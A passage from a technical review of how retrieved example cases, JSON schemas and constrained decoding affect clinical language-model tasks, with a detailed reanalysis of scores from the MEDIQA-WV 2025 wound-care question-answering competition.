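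Training may explain some of this. Li and colleagues mention giving the models mislabelled examples "during training", and LLaMA2-13B scored 97.60 on PHarmKG with no retrieval, which would be remarkable for a model of that age given only instructions. They seem to have fine-tuned the models on each dataset, though they don't describe how. If they did, the first row of the table is not zero-shot prompting, because the models had already learned something about the format and labels. Fine-tuning can also teach a model how far to rely on exemplars. BioRAB is therefore better evidence about trained systems than about ready-made models that see past cases only in the prompt, as in Karim and Uzuner's system.

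### When exemplars lower the score

Four of the five models scored lower on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, with each of the three retrievers than without retrieval. Even with the best retriever for each, Phi-4 fell from 66.18 to 35.49, LLaMA3-8B from 55.91 to 37.79, MedLLaMA-13B from 46.47 to 37.86, and LLaMA2-13B from 41.52 to 40.42. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 20.91 to 28.39, but its score without retrieval was about what guessing would give on questions with five options, so those answers may have been in a format that the scoring could not parse.

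Li and colleagues suggest that the training questions contain too little knowledge compared with a large collection such as PubMed, the main database of medical papers. That could explain why retrieval didn't help, but not why Phi-4 lost 30 points. The exemplar may have distracted the models, since one question having the answer "C" is no reason to choose C for another. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) included only the most similar case in each prompt. LLaMA2-13B scored 40.42 on MedMCQA when the retrieved answers were correct and 37.28 when they were all wrong, so their correctness made only a small difference.

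The models were also poor at recognizing mislabelled cases. For questions where such a case had led to a wrong answer, Li and colleagues asked the model whether the case was misleading. It identified the problem in 11.18% of the SDoH questions and none of the BioNLI questions. These rates may be unreliable, because the published instruction tells the model to answer "False" if the case is misleading, while the scoring treats "True" as the correct answer.

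Having GPT-4 correct the labels first worked better. When every label in the BioNLI store was wrong, this raised the score from 58.52 to 72.77, compared with 91.19 for correct labels. On SemClass, labelling the unlabelled store with GPT-4 raised the score from 6.83 to 75.17. That is slightly lower than the score without any exemplars, so the new labels restored the format but had no other measurable benefit.

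### Exemplars with medical images

In *SMMILE* (2025), Rabow, Kim and colleagues tested whether models can learn from medical images in the prompt. Eleven medical experts (nine doctors and two students) wrote 111 problems, each with a question about an image and at least two exemplars designed to show how to do the task. The benchmark therefore tests learning from well-chosen exemplars, not retrieval.

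Rabow and colleagues tested 15 models with and without the exemplars. They scored the free-text answers with an LLM judge, Llama 3.3, and had clinicians mark them. In a multiple-choice version, the model picked from a list of the answers that appeared in the exemplars. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models, without and with exemplars.

| Model | LLM judge | Clinicians | Multiple choice |
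|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 → 49.9 | 33.3 → 43.2 | 49.7 → 58.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 → 36.2 | 39.2 → 44.1 | 56.1 → 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.9 → 42.6 | 26.1 → 31.5 | 52.3 → 54.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 31.8 → 40.7 | 36.9 → 33.3 | 55.0 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.6 → 33.6 | 23.4 → 23.4 | 37.6 → 27.4 |

Adding exemplars to the prompt raised the LLM judge's scores more than the clinicians'. In the paper's results table, the average gain across all 15 models is 6.7 points in the judge's scores (the text gives 8.0) and 4.2 in the clinicians'. For Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, the judge's score rose by nearly 9 points while the clinicians' score fell. Rabow and colleagues suggest that the judge may accept answers that match the exemplars' format and phrasing even when they are not clinically adequate.

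With exemplars, the same model's answers improved in format but not in accuracy. Rabow and colleagues also counted the answers that matched the expert's word for word, apart from details such as punctuation. Without exemplars, no model's answers matched on more than 3.65% of the problems. With them, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's answers matched on 30.5%, even though the clinicians marked fewer of its answers correct than they had without exemplars.

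Multiple-choice questions come closer to isolating the link, because the prompt lists the possible answers with or without exemplars. On these questions, exemplars raised the scores of only three of the 15 models and lowered those of 11. The remaining model, LLaVA-Med-7B, scored zero both times. Part of the decline may come from the difficulty of handling several images at once, which would also be a problem for retrieved wound cases.

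Copying is again a useful baseline. A program that repeated the answer of a randomly chosen exemplar would get 27.9% of the free-text problems right according to the judge, and seven of the 15 models scored lower than that even with exemplars. The score of a model that saw none of the images rose from 5.3% to 16.5% when it could read the exemplars' questions and answers. An improvement on image questions therefore does not prove that a model has learned anything from the images.

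### Relevance, number and order

Rabow and colleagues added one irrelevant example to each problem and tested nine models. The average score fell from 24.9% to 22.7% when they chose the example at random, and to 22.6% when they chose it from the same medical specialty, so sharing a specialty didn't make the example less harmful. The effect is small and varied by model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher with the added example. But the result suggests that an example should demonstrate the same task as the problem, while a similarity search may only find one on the same subject.

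BioRAB included a harsher version of this test, in which the store held cases from other tasks. The model scored 10.08 on ADE, compared with 26.76 without exemplars, and often returned too much of the sentence. When asked for a drug's side effect, for example, it answered "hypoxemia and hypotension induced by nimodipine" when the correct answer was "hypotension". However, the BioNLI score rose from 63.20 without exemplars to 80.32, so cases from other tasks are not always harmful.

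More exemplars do not reliably help either. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight, whether the labels were correct or random. They suggest that a few examples are enough to show the format and the labels, and that more would matter mainly for learning the link between inputs and labels. In SMMILE, the five models that Rabow and colleagues examined closely did clearly better than with zero-shot prompting on problems with two exemplars, but their results on problems with more exemplars were erratic and sometimes worse than zero-shot. The number of exemplars may not explain this difference, because experts decided how many each problem needed, and the problems with many may have been harder.

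The order of the exemplars had a much larger effect. Rabow and colleagues selected 69 problems in which at least one exemplar had the same answer as the new question. Moving such an exemplar to the end of the list raised scores by up to 71 points, while moving it to the start lowered them by up to 47 points. All nine models did worse when it came first. Rabow and colleagues call this recency bias.

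The result may have more to do with copying than with learning. A model that tends to repeat the last answer it read will do very well whenever that answer is correct. A developer doesn't know the correct answer in advance, and can only place the most similar case last and hope its answer fits. When it doesn't, the same tendency makes an error more likely. If two retrieved cases involve similar-looking wounds but only one is infected, the order of the cases could decide the model's label.

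### Do stronger models still need exemplars?

A model that follows instructions well can learn the format and the allowed labels from a written list. Developers can also enforce both with constrained decoding, which blocks invalid output as the model writes. Exemplars should therefore contribute less, and tests on mathematics problems support this.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used test software scored zero-shot answers too low. The models were instructed to put the final answer inside a box marker, but the software took the last number in the output. Exemplars led the models to finish with the answer, so the exemplars appeared to improve the models' mathematics. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the software, zero-shot prompting did better than their standard exemplars on a set of school mathematics problems.

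They then tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars from the training data. For recent models such as Qwen2.5-72B, the results were mostly equal to or worse than those from zero-shot prompting. Replacing half of the exemplars' text with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that their content had little influence on the answers. Exemplars did help weaker or older models such as LLaMA2-7B, by showing reasoning steps that these models struggled to produce on their own.

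BioRAB reports more mixed results. On ChemProt, which asks for relations between chemicals and proteins, retrieved cases raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 21.32 to as much as 86.91. Qwen2.5-32B scored 88.09 without retrieved cases and did not improve with them. But on ADE and SemClass, they raised its scores by 19 and 30 points.

Results are also mixed for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the follow-up to Medprompt, Microsoft's method of prompting with similar exam questions, including examples in the prompt lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview. But in Deng and colleagues' study, two retrieved cases made DeepSeek-R1 clearly more likely to list the correct diagnosis in its top ten. GPT-5.2 gained even more in Lee and colleagues' study, although the cases available for retrieval there included the published report on which each question was based.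 The cases in these two studies probably helped through their medical content, since neither model should need help to write a list of diagnoses or choose an answer.

These reasoning models all predate 2026, so the results may not hold for current ones. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval of reference texts rather than labelled cases. Across five open models and ten sets of biomedical questions, retrieval typically changed scores by only 1 to 2 points, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of retriever or collection. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' limited ability to use the retrieved texts.

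Retrieved cases are most likely to remain useful when the answer depends on local conventions that no model could learn from public data, such as how one clinic handles prescription renewals or when its nurses label a wound "unclear". A developer can check this by running the same questions with retrieved cases, with random cases, and with retrieved cases whose labels are deliberately wrong. If all three give similar scores, the model is probably taking little more than format and style from the cases.

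## Keeping answers in the required format

Exemplars are useful even if they only keep answers in the required format, because hospital software has to store, search and act on those answers. A nurse can understand "scraped shin, hardly any fluid", but a program that counts lower-leg wounds or flags an increase in drainage needs the same facts in fixed fields and standard terms.

### Fields and allowed values

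The wound-care task asks for a short reply to the patient and a record of the wound. Developers usually write such records in JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with its value. A record for a grazed knee might look like this:

```json
{
  "wound_type": "traumatic",
  "wound_thickness": "stage_II",
  "tissue_color": "red_moist",
  "drainage_amount": "scant",
  "drainage_type": "serous",
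  "infection": "not_infected",
  "anatomic_locations": ["knee"]
}
```

In the wound-care schema, each of these fields has a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of allowed values. For example, Karim and Uzuner list none, scant, minimal, moderate and copious as the allowed amounts of drainage. Without such a list, one record might have "shin" and another "lower leg", and a search for either term would miss records that use the other.

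Other schemas are much larger. The one for Karim and Uzuner's nursing transcripts has 193 possible observations, 142 of them with closed vocabularies. Small deviations can also cause problems, even when a doctor would understand them. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, found models writing the procedure code 74140 as "CPT_74140", which a billing system would reject, and writing "BD" for twice daily, where the schema required the American "BID".

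### Instructions and exemplars

The simplest approach is to describe the JSON schema in the prompt and ask the model to output only JSON that matches it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a paper on turning doctors' notes into billing codes, reports two typical failures. Some models wrapped the JSON in formatting marks, and others added "helpful" text around it. Either can stop the program that parses the JSON.

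An exemplar makes these formatting failures less likely. If the prompt contains two records with the field "wound_type" and the value "traumatic", the model is more likely to use the same strings in the third. But it can still produce others, so over thousands of records a few will still be wrong.

In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without exemplars on a task where models list the tests, drugs and follow-up visits that a doctor orders during a consultation. Across four small open models, 10–20% of outputs had parsing problems without exemplars (zero-shot) and 1–4% had them with exemplars. They did not choose the exemplars by similarity, so this gain did not depend on finding a similar case. The gain may also partly reflect a flaw in the instructions. The sample order in them uses single quotation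 marks, which JSON does not allow, so a model that copied it exactly would have produced invalid JSON.

Although Shen's prompts contained the full schema and two example outputs, three open models still broke a rule in 106 of 960 records. In 102 of these, the first error was a value outside the allowed list or a code that didn't match the required pattern.

### Clean-up and repair

Most systems therefore check the output with ordinary code. In Karim and Uzuner's wound-care system, the code removes formatting marks and any text before the opening brace, parses the rest, and discards any value not on the allowed list. Their nursing system also gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes, because the model writes only an observation's number and value, and the code looks up its name and type.

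Discarding an invalid value makes the record valid but loses information. If the model entered "trauma", for example, discarding it would remove a wound type that was essentially right. A list of synonyms could convert "trauma" to "traumatic", but other conversions require a guess, such as whether "leg" means the thigh or the lower leg.

Clean-up can also hide larger omissions. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) had models list the medical terms in sentences from case reports. When an output hit the length limit, their code kept the complete entries and closed the list where possible. For fine-tuned models with a 900-token limit, these shortened lists held only 57–59% of the correct terms, versus 91–94% for lists that ended normally. The affected sentences also contained more terms, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference.

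Another option is to return the errors to the model. Shen's program lists each invalid field and the rule it broke, then prompts the same model for a new record, up to three times. This raised the share of valid records from 89.0% to 99.0% and required an average of 1.11 to 1.20 model calls per record.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output instead of correcting it. It adds a step each time the model is about to choose a token:

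1. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, given the schema and the text so far.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. The model chooses from the tokens that are left.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a formula, which in simplified form is

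P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if the schema allows token t, and 0 otherwise

P(t) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model has just opened the quotation marks for the wound type, and the schema allows "traumatic" and "surgical" but not "trauma". With invented probabilities, the next two choices might look like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
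|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | trauma | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| (nothing) | surgical | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (nothing) | injury | 0.20 | 0 |
| (nothing) | cut | 0.10 | 0 |
| trauma | closing quotation mark | 0.70 | 0 |
| trauma | tic | 0.25 | 1 |
| trauma | -related | 0.05 | 0 |

The token "trauma" passes the first check because it is the beginning of "traumatic". The software blocks it at the second check, where a closing quotation mark would have made "trauma" the complete value. Without blocking, the model would have written "trauma" with probability 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and "traumatic" with probability 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Blocking raises the probability of "traumatic" to 0.86.

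*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* uses constrained decoding to guarantee that each treatment plan has the expected structure and that its citations are in the right format. In practice, constrained decoding does not always produce valid output. *LEAF*, which extracts 35 symptoms from records of traditional Chinese medicine, combined it with four fixed exemplars and got valid JSON for 96.0–100% of records. One of its models sometimes added formatting marks despite the constraint. An output can also reach the length limit before the record is complete.

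### Rates of valid output

*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) describes a diagnosis system in which GPT-4o-mini listed possible diagnoses from retrieved reference passages and simulated blood-test results. The parser could read 96 of 100 outputs. The table compares this with the other clinical results.

| Study | Method | Valid outputs |
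|---|---|---|
| Corbeil and colleagues, open models | instructions | 80–90% |
| Corbeil and colleagues, open models | instructions and exemplars | 96–99% |
| Feto and colleagues | instructions and reference passages | 96% |
| Shen | schema and two examples | 89.0% |
| Shen | schema, two examples and repair | 99.0% |
| *LEAF* | four exemplars and constrained decoding | 96.0–100% |

Corbeil's and Feto's teams counted outputs that a parser could read. Shen also checked the value in every field, so Shen's 89.0% rate reflects a stricter test.

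None of these studies compares exemplars with constrained decoding on the same task. Corbeil and colleagues mention constrained decoding only as future work, and *LEAF* reports no results with the exemplars or the constraint removed. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against patient records, sensibly combines fixed exemplars, constrained decoding and a repair step, but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

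### Does the constraint make answers worse?

The effect of constrained decoding on accuracy varies across tests outside medicine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking alone changed accuracy by between +5.7 and −3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Format Tax* (2026), enforcement raised the share of valid outputs on reasoning tests from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. *STAGE* (2026) found that enforcement raised the share of valid records from a small model by three points but lowered the accuracy of their values by two points.

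Nguyen and colleagues argue that such losses come mostly from differences in the prompt and the requested format. They prove that if the schema allows the correct answer, blocking other tokens cannot reduce that answer's probability, because it only divides the probability by numbers no greater than 1. In their experiments, ruling out impossible answers, much as a closed vocabulary does, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

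Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, while *The Format Tax* counts it as right in its accuracy figures. The first method is closer to hospital use, because hospital software can't use a record it can't read. The proof also assumes that the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same, which is false if the constraint applies to the reasoning too.

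Han and colleagues saw this happen in their clinical task with LLM-jp-4-32B, a model that normally reasons in writing before it answers. Its F1 score fell from 0.150 to zero when the format constraint applied to its whole output. When the model could reason freely and the constraint applied only to the final list, it scored 0.172, though it was also allowed a longer output.

For the seven models without this problem, the constraint changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008, so format was not their main difficulty. The best zero-shot score was 0.337, while fine-tuning brought all the models with at least 13 billion parameters above 0.88. Training examples show how annotators apply the labels, which a list of allowed labels doesn't explain. Examples in the prompt might supply some of the same information, but Han and colleagues did not test them.

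Karim and Uzuner tested exemplars on the nursing transcripts. With the full schema in the prompt, adding retrieved exemplars raised F1 from 61.3% to 72.5% for Llama 4 Scout and from 77.3% to 80.3% for GPT-5.2. They attribute the gains to the exemplars showing both the format and what counts as an observation. Since their code removed many formatting errors before scoring, much of the gain probably came from content rather than formatting.

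### Valid records can be false

A parser would accept the same record of the grazed knee even if the wound were infected, because the schema only defines which values are allowed. Checking which value is true requires the photograph, the patient or a clinician.

In Feto and colleagues' system, only 69 of the 96 readable outputs mentioned the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o also graded how well the retrieved passages supported each output. The average grade was 3.60 out of 5 when an earlier stage of the system had identified the disease correctly, and 3.63 in the only eight cases where it had not. Although there were few such cases, they show that an answer can be wrong even when it is well formatted and faithful to its sources.

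Karim and Uzuner's best nursing system produced 608 incorrect entries after all the checks. It filled in "secondary diagnosis" 61 times, although the experts used that field only three times. However, mismatched numbering, such as "3" where the reference had "03", caused 159 of the 608 errors, and some of these entries were clinically correct.

Repair can turn a true value into a false one. One of the records that Shen's program failed to fix gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, a unit missing from the allowed list. Changing the unit to "mg" would have satisfied the schema but altered the dose. The schema also required the fields for allergy checks and drug-interaction checks to be "true". If a model correctly entered "false" because nobody had checked, the program would reject the record and request a correction.

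### Leaving room for "cannot tell"

Restricting a model to a fixed list of values can force it to make up an answer when none of those values is known to be true. Suppose a photograph is blurred, and the model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.6, "not_infected" 0.3 and "infected" 0.1. If the schema has no "unclear" option, constrained decoding raises "not_infected" to 0.75. The record then contains a definite finding and omits the model's uncertainty.

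The wound schema allows "unclear" for infection, but the drainage amounts that Karim and Uzuner list range from none to copious, with no value for a wound hidden under a dressing. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, counts a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is empty, and counts a missing value as an omission if the source contains one. A developer who tracks both can see whether making a field required replaces omissions with hallucinations.

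*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that had no answer. One set of prompts gave the number of replies to a social media post, but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in every trial when it had to fill a required sentiment field. It never invented one when the field allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value.

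The extra option did not help every model. The nine open models still invented reactions in 60–100% of trials. When Usman enforced the schema with constrained decoding, five of them never chose "insufficient evidence" for the sentiment field in 40 trials each. When the fields were required, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead explained in prose that it could not fill them honestly. All 40 of those answers would be failures if scored only on whether the output was valid.

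Free text leaves more room to express doubt than a fixed list of options does. In a second test, Usman asked GPT-5.5 about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because that field had a fixed list of moods. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote that none was available. A wound-care model could likewise write in its message to the patient that the photograph is too blurred to judge, while entering "not_infected" in the record.

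Models also need to use the "unclear" option correctly. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two models extract 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries and mark each as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Three differently worded prompts often led to different answers, but most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models were fairly consistent about whether a finding was present, but much less consistent about whether it was recorded as absent or not mentioned.

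Example cases in the prompt can show when clinicians enter "unclear" only if at least one of them has that answer. At the rate of "unclear" answers in the wound data, two cases drawn at random would include none about four times in five.

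## The wound-care shared task

Karim and Uzuner built their wound-care system for MEDIQA-WV 2025, a shared task, or competition in which several teams work on the same data. They ran one model with no exemplars, with fixed exemplars and with retrieved exemplars, then searched the answers for hallucinations. Much of the improvement with retrieval may have come from something other than better medical advice, so the results may be weaker evidence for retrieval than they appear.

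The goal of MEDIQA, the project behind the competition, was to produce draft replies that would help doctors answer patients' messages faster. Teams received the training data on June 9, 2025, and the test questions on July 14, and had until July 31 to submit their answers.

### Questions and expert replies

*Overview of the MEDIQA-WV 2025 Shared Task on Woundcare Visual Question Answering* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's dataset, WoundcareVQA, which holds 477 questions about wounds, each with at least one photograph. The questions came from two Chinese internet forums, and nurses and a medical translator put them into English. An emergency physician, an emergency doctor in training and a general surgeon, all working in the United States, wrote the replies. They worked only from the forum posts and could not examine the wounds or ask follow-up questions.

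| Part of the data | Cases | Photographs | Expert replies per case | Average length of reply in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 279 | 449 | 1 | 29 words |
| Validation | 105 | 147 | 2 | 41 words |
| Test | 93 | 152 | 3 | 47 words |

Each test case has three replies because good answers can differ. In one case, someone who had been scratched by a cat through thick jeans asked whether a rabies vaccine was necessary. The first doctor said no. The second recommended the vaccine if nobody knew the cat's vaccination status and the cat could not be quarantined. The third thought it unnecessary unless rabies was common in the area. The cases available for retrieval have only one reply each, so a model that retrieves a similar case gets one doctor's opinion and no sign that others might disagree.

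### The scores

The organizers scored only the reply to the patient, not the structured wound record that Karim and Uzuner's system also produces. They compared each reply with the experts' replies using BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings so that synonyms can also match.

Three LLM judges (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also graded each answer, given the patient's message and the experts' replies. A grade of 0 meant incomplete and possibly wrong, 0.5 meant incomplete but partly correct, and 1 meant complete and correct. A complete answer with one fabricated detail fits none of these descriptions, so the grades are a poor measure of hallucination.

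Karim and Uzuner tested four prompts with Llama 4 Scout. The fixed exemplars were two training cases that they chose after trying them on the validation set. The scores are out of 100.

| Prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 1.73 | 14.00 | 21.60 | 14.10 |
| Two fixed cases | 4.67 | 23.50 | 33.90 | 23.63 |
| Two cases retrieved by text | 7.31 | 43.31 | 53.23 | 41.07 |
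| Two cases retrieved by text and image | 8.89 | 42.19 | 55.38 | 41.37 |

Replacing the fixed cases with cases retrieved by text raised the average score by 17.4 points. Adding image similarity to the search raised it by only another 0.3. Durgapraveen and colleagues, who entered as EXL Health AI Lab, won with an average score of 47.30, using InternVL3-38B with 25 retrieved cases.

Karim and Uzuner report that they came third in a field of 19 teams and 51 submissions. The organizers count three teams and 14 submissions. In the organizers' table for English, Karim and Uzuner's best run is seventh, behind six runs from EXL. The larger figures may come from Codabench, the website that hosted the competition, but neither paper explains the difference.

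### Two ways of calculating the average

The organizers also ran three models without exemplars as baselines. They averaged the baselines' scores differently from the teams', so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.571 and GPT-4o's 0.552 are not directly comparable with EXL's winning 0.473. The baseline averages are means of all six scores in the organizers' table, while the team averages match the mean of only four: BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the GPT-4o judge. For the winning run, (0.099 + 0.456 + 0.622 + 0.715) / 4 = 0.473.

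The third column of numbers below is based on all six scores for every system. The last column gives the DeepSeek-V3 judge's scores separately because the other two judges were also baselines.

| System | Exemplars | Published average | Mean of all six scores | DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.791 |
| GPT-4o | none | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.756 |
| EXL, InternVL3-38B | 25 retrieved | 0.473 | 0.537 | 0.682 |
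| EXL, MedGemma-27B | 5 retrieved | 0.457 | 0.509 | 0.635 |
| Karim and Uzuner, text | 2 retrieved | 0.411 | 0.466 | 0.589 |
| Karim and Uzuner, text and image | 2 retrieved | 0.414 | 0.457 | 0.535 |
| Qwen-VL | none | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.513 |
| Karim and Uzuner, fixed | 2 fixed | 0.236 | 0.261 | 0.321 |
| Karim and Uzuner, zero-shot | none | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.210 |

The recalculation brings EXL much closer to the two large baselines. It also moves Karim and Uzuner's retrieval runs above Qwen-VL, a small model with 7 billion parameters. Yim and colleagues call Qwen-VL's results comparable to those of the retrieval systems, but that claim is harder to support when every system is scored with the same formula.

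On the four scores alone, EXL would come first with 0.473, ahead of GPT-4o (0.456) and Gemini (0.454). The order changes because the LLM judges' scores make up a quarter of the four-score average but half of the six-score average. The weight given to the judges therefore determines whether the best retrieval system beat the best models without exemplars.

The choice of formula also affects Karim and Uzuner's conclusion that searching by text and image works best. Searching by both did better on BLEU and with GPT-4o as judge, but searching by text alone did better on ROUGE-L, on BERTScore and with the other two judges. The published average leaves out those two judges. When all six scores are averaged, text alone comes out slightly ahead, so there is no good evidence that comparing photographs helped.

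A model may favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. Gemini scored its own baseline 8.6 points above GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o scored its own 0.5 points above Gemini's. DeepSeek-V3, which had no answers in the competition, scored Gemini's 3.5 points above GPT-4o's. Gemini and GPT-4o each rated their own answers higher, relative to the other's, than DeepSeek did. Such favouritism can't explain why both baselines beat EXL, because DeepSeek also scored them 7 to 11 points above EXL.

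Gemini and GPT-4o are much larger than the models the teams used, which probably accounts for most of their lead. The organizers also told the baselines to write no more than 41 words, the average length of an expert reply in the validation data, while other systems had to infer a suitable length from exemplars. A fair test of retrieval would give the same large model the same instructions with and without similar cases, but none of the entries did this.

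These baseline models are now old, but newer ones still make many errors with wounds. Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, asked six models 12 questions about each of 20 wounds and had clinicians grade the answers. ChatGPT did best, with 174 of 240 answers correct, while Claude got 149 right. Retrieving similar cases might therefore help current models too, but the shared task can't show whether it would.

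### Missing answers in the zero-shot run

Karim and Uzuner's comparison of their own four prompts avoids the problem of different models but has another weakness. They attribute the very low zero-shot scores largely to the model's failure to produce the required JSON. Their software expected the reply to the patient in the same JSON record as the wound labels, so a misplaced bracket could lose the whole reply, however good its advice.

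The BERTScores suggest that this happened often. Every other English run scored between 0.59 and 0.62, but the organizers report 0.192 for Karim and Uzuner's zero-shot run and 0.325 for their run with fixed exemplars. Even bad advice in fluent English would normally score higher. Karim and Uzuner report higher BERTScores for the two runs, 0.290 and 0.416, but their published averages of 14.10 and 23.63 can be reproduced only with the organizers' figures.

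Missing answers probably count as zero. In the Chinese version of the task, all three judges gave Karim and Uzuner's runs a score of 0.011, which is almost exactly 1/93. The runs would get that score if the organizers received one good answer and counted the other 92 as zero.

If missing English answers also counted as zero, and the rest had a typical BERTScore of 0.60, one can estimate how many answers reached the scoring:

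- zero-shot: 0.192 / 0.60 = 0.32, or about 30 of 93 answers
- fixed exemplars: 0.325 / 0.60 = 0.54, or about 50 of 93 answers

The same calculation with ROUGE-L, where the retrieval runs scored about 0.43, gives 0.33 and 0.55, so the two metrics agree.

The three judges' scores for the zero-shot run average 0.204, and dividing by 0.32 gives an estimate of about 0.64 per surviving answer. The same estimate for fixed exemplars is about 0.59. The two retrieval runs, which lost almost no answers, averaged 0.55 and 0.56. By this estimate, the zero-shot answers that reached the judges were at least as good as those written with retrieved cases.

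This estimate is rough, and the model may have produced valid JSON more often for easy questions. Karim and Uzuner's error analysis also seems to contradict it, since they count only one empty reply among the 93 zero-shot answers. But they kept the model's raw outputs, so their analysis may include replies that never reached the organizers. If the estimate is nearly right, most of the rise from 14 to 41 came from the scoring program being able to read more of the answers, and the averages provide no evidence that the medical advice improved.

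Oddly, fixed exemplars also solved much less of the problem than retrieved ones. Both prompts contained two complete cases in the required format, and a case about a more similar wound should not make the model better at closing brackets. Perhaps the runs differed in some other way, such as how the software cleaned up the output. Using constrained decoding or the same repair step in all four runs would have separated the effects of the exemplars' format and content.

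### Fewer claims of infection

The main evidence for less hallucination comes from a check that does not use the organizers' scores. Karim and Uzuner looked for answers that asserted an infection when the patient's message contained no sign of one. They found 31 among the 93 zero-shot answers and 6 among the 93 written with cases retrieved by text and image. About a quarter of the 31 were hedged, with wording such as "may be infected".

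This is a large drop, and it fits the example in which the model stopped recommending antibiotics for an apparently uninfected wound. But the check for signs of infection covered only the patient's message. It would therefore count a correct statement that the wound is infected as a hallucination if the photograph showed pus that the patient didn't mention, and it would miss a false claim of infection if the patient mentioned redness in a wound that was healing and not infected.

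The check also cannot detect a missed infection, which is usually more dangerous for a patient than an unnecessary warning. A model that output "there is no infection" for every patient would get a perfect score. Karim and Uzuner had no expert labels for the test cases, so they could not tell how many of the 25 claims that disappeared had been false, or whether the system had begun to miss real infections.

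Only 5.2% of the labelled wounds in the case store are infected, so a model could report infection less often simply by copying its exemplars' labels. This would reduce false alarms in a population like the one in the store, even if the model made no better use of the photograph.

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the system still entered "infected" for about 25 of the test wounds (27.2%). If infections were as common in the test set as in the rest of the data, only about five wounds would have been infected. The check flagged six answers, so in most of the other cases either the message mentioned a possible sign of infection or the reply did not repeat what was in the record. Many of these labels could be false alarms that the check was not designed to find.

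### Similar cases and random cases

Karim and Uzuner did not try random exemplars, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Ben Abacha, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues, a Microsoft team that includes two of the competition's organizers, tried them on the same dataset. They asked GPT-4.1 to label the test photographs for infection and wound type. One prompt included five random training cases, and another included the five with the most similar photographs, as judged by MedImageInsight, an encoder for medical images. The team also tried a simple vote among the five most similar cases, with no language model. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

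| Method | Infection | Wound type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no exemplars | 37.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1, five random cases | 72.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4.1, five similar cases | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Vote among the five nearest cases | 72.7 | 83.3 |

For infection, random cases supplied nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. The percentages correspond to 57, 110 and 117 correct labels for 152 photographs, so random cases corrected a net 53 labels and similar cases seven more. The difference of seven is even less certain because several photographs can show the same wound. Most of the benefit therefore came from information any five cases would provide, such as how rarely the experts chose "infected" or what they meant by "unclear".

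Similarity mattered more for wound type, where using similar cases instead of random ones raised the score by 14 points. But the vote without a language model scored even higher, so GPT-4.1 sometimes rejected a correct label that most of its examples shared.

Even the best of these figures may not be impressive. In the training and validation data, always answering "not infected" would be right 84.6% of the time, and always answering "traumatic" would be right 85.9%. If the test set has a similar mix, both strategies would beat every method in the table. Ben Abacha and colleagues do not report the test mix, which may well be different. They also do not report how many infected wounds each method missed, though they had the labels to count them.

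### Were the answers more specific?

Karim and Uzuner also claim that retrieval made answers less generic. They checked whether the answers to three common questions contained the information the patient asked for.

| Patient's question | No exemplars | Two retrieved cases |
|---|---|---|
| How long will healing take? | 1 of 16 gave a time | 7 of 44 gave a time |
| What should I do about stitches? | 4 of 13 addressed it | 4 of 13 addressed it |
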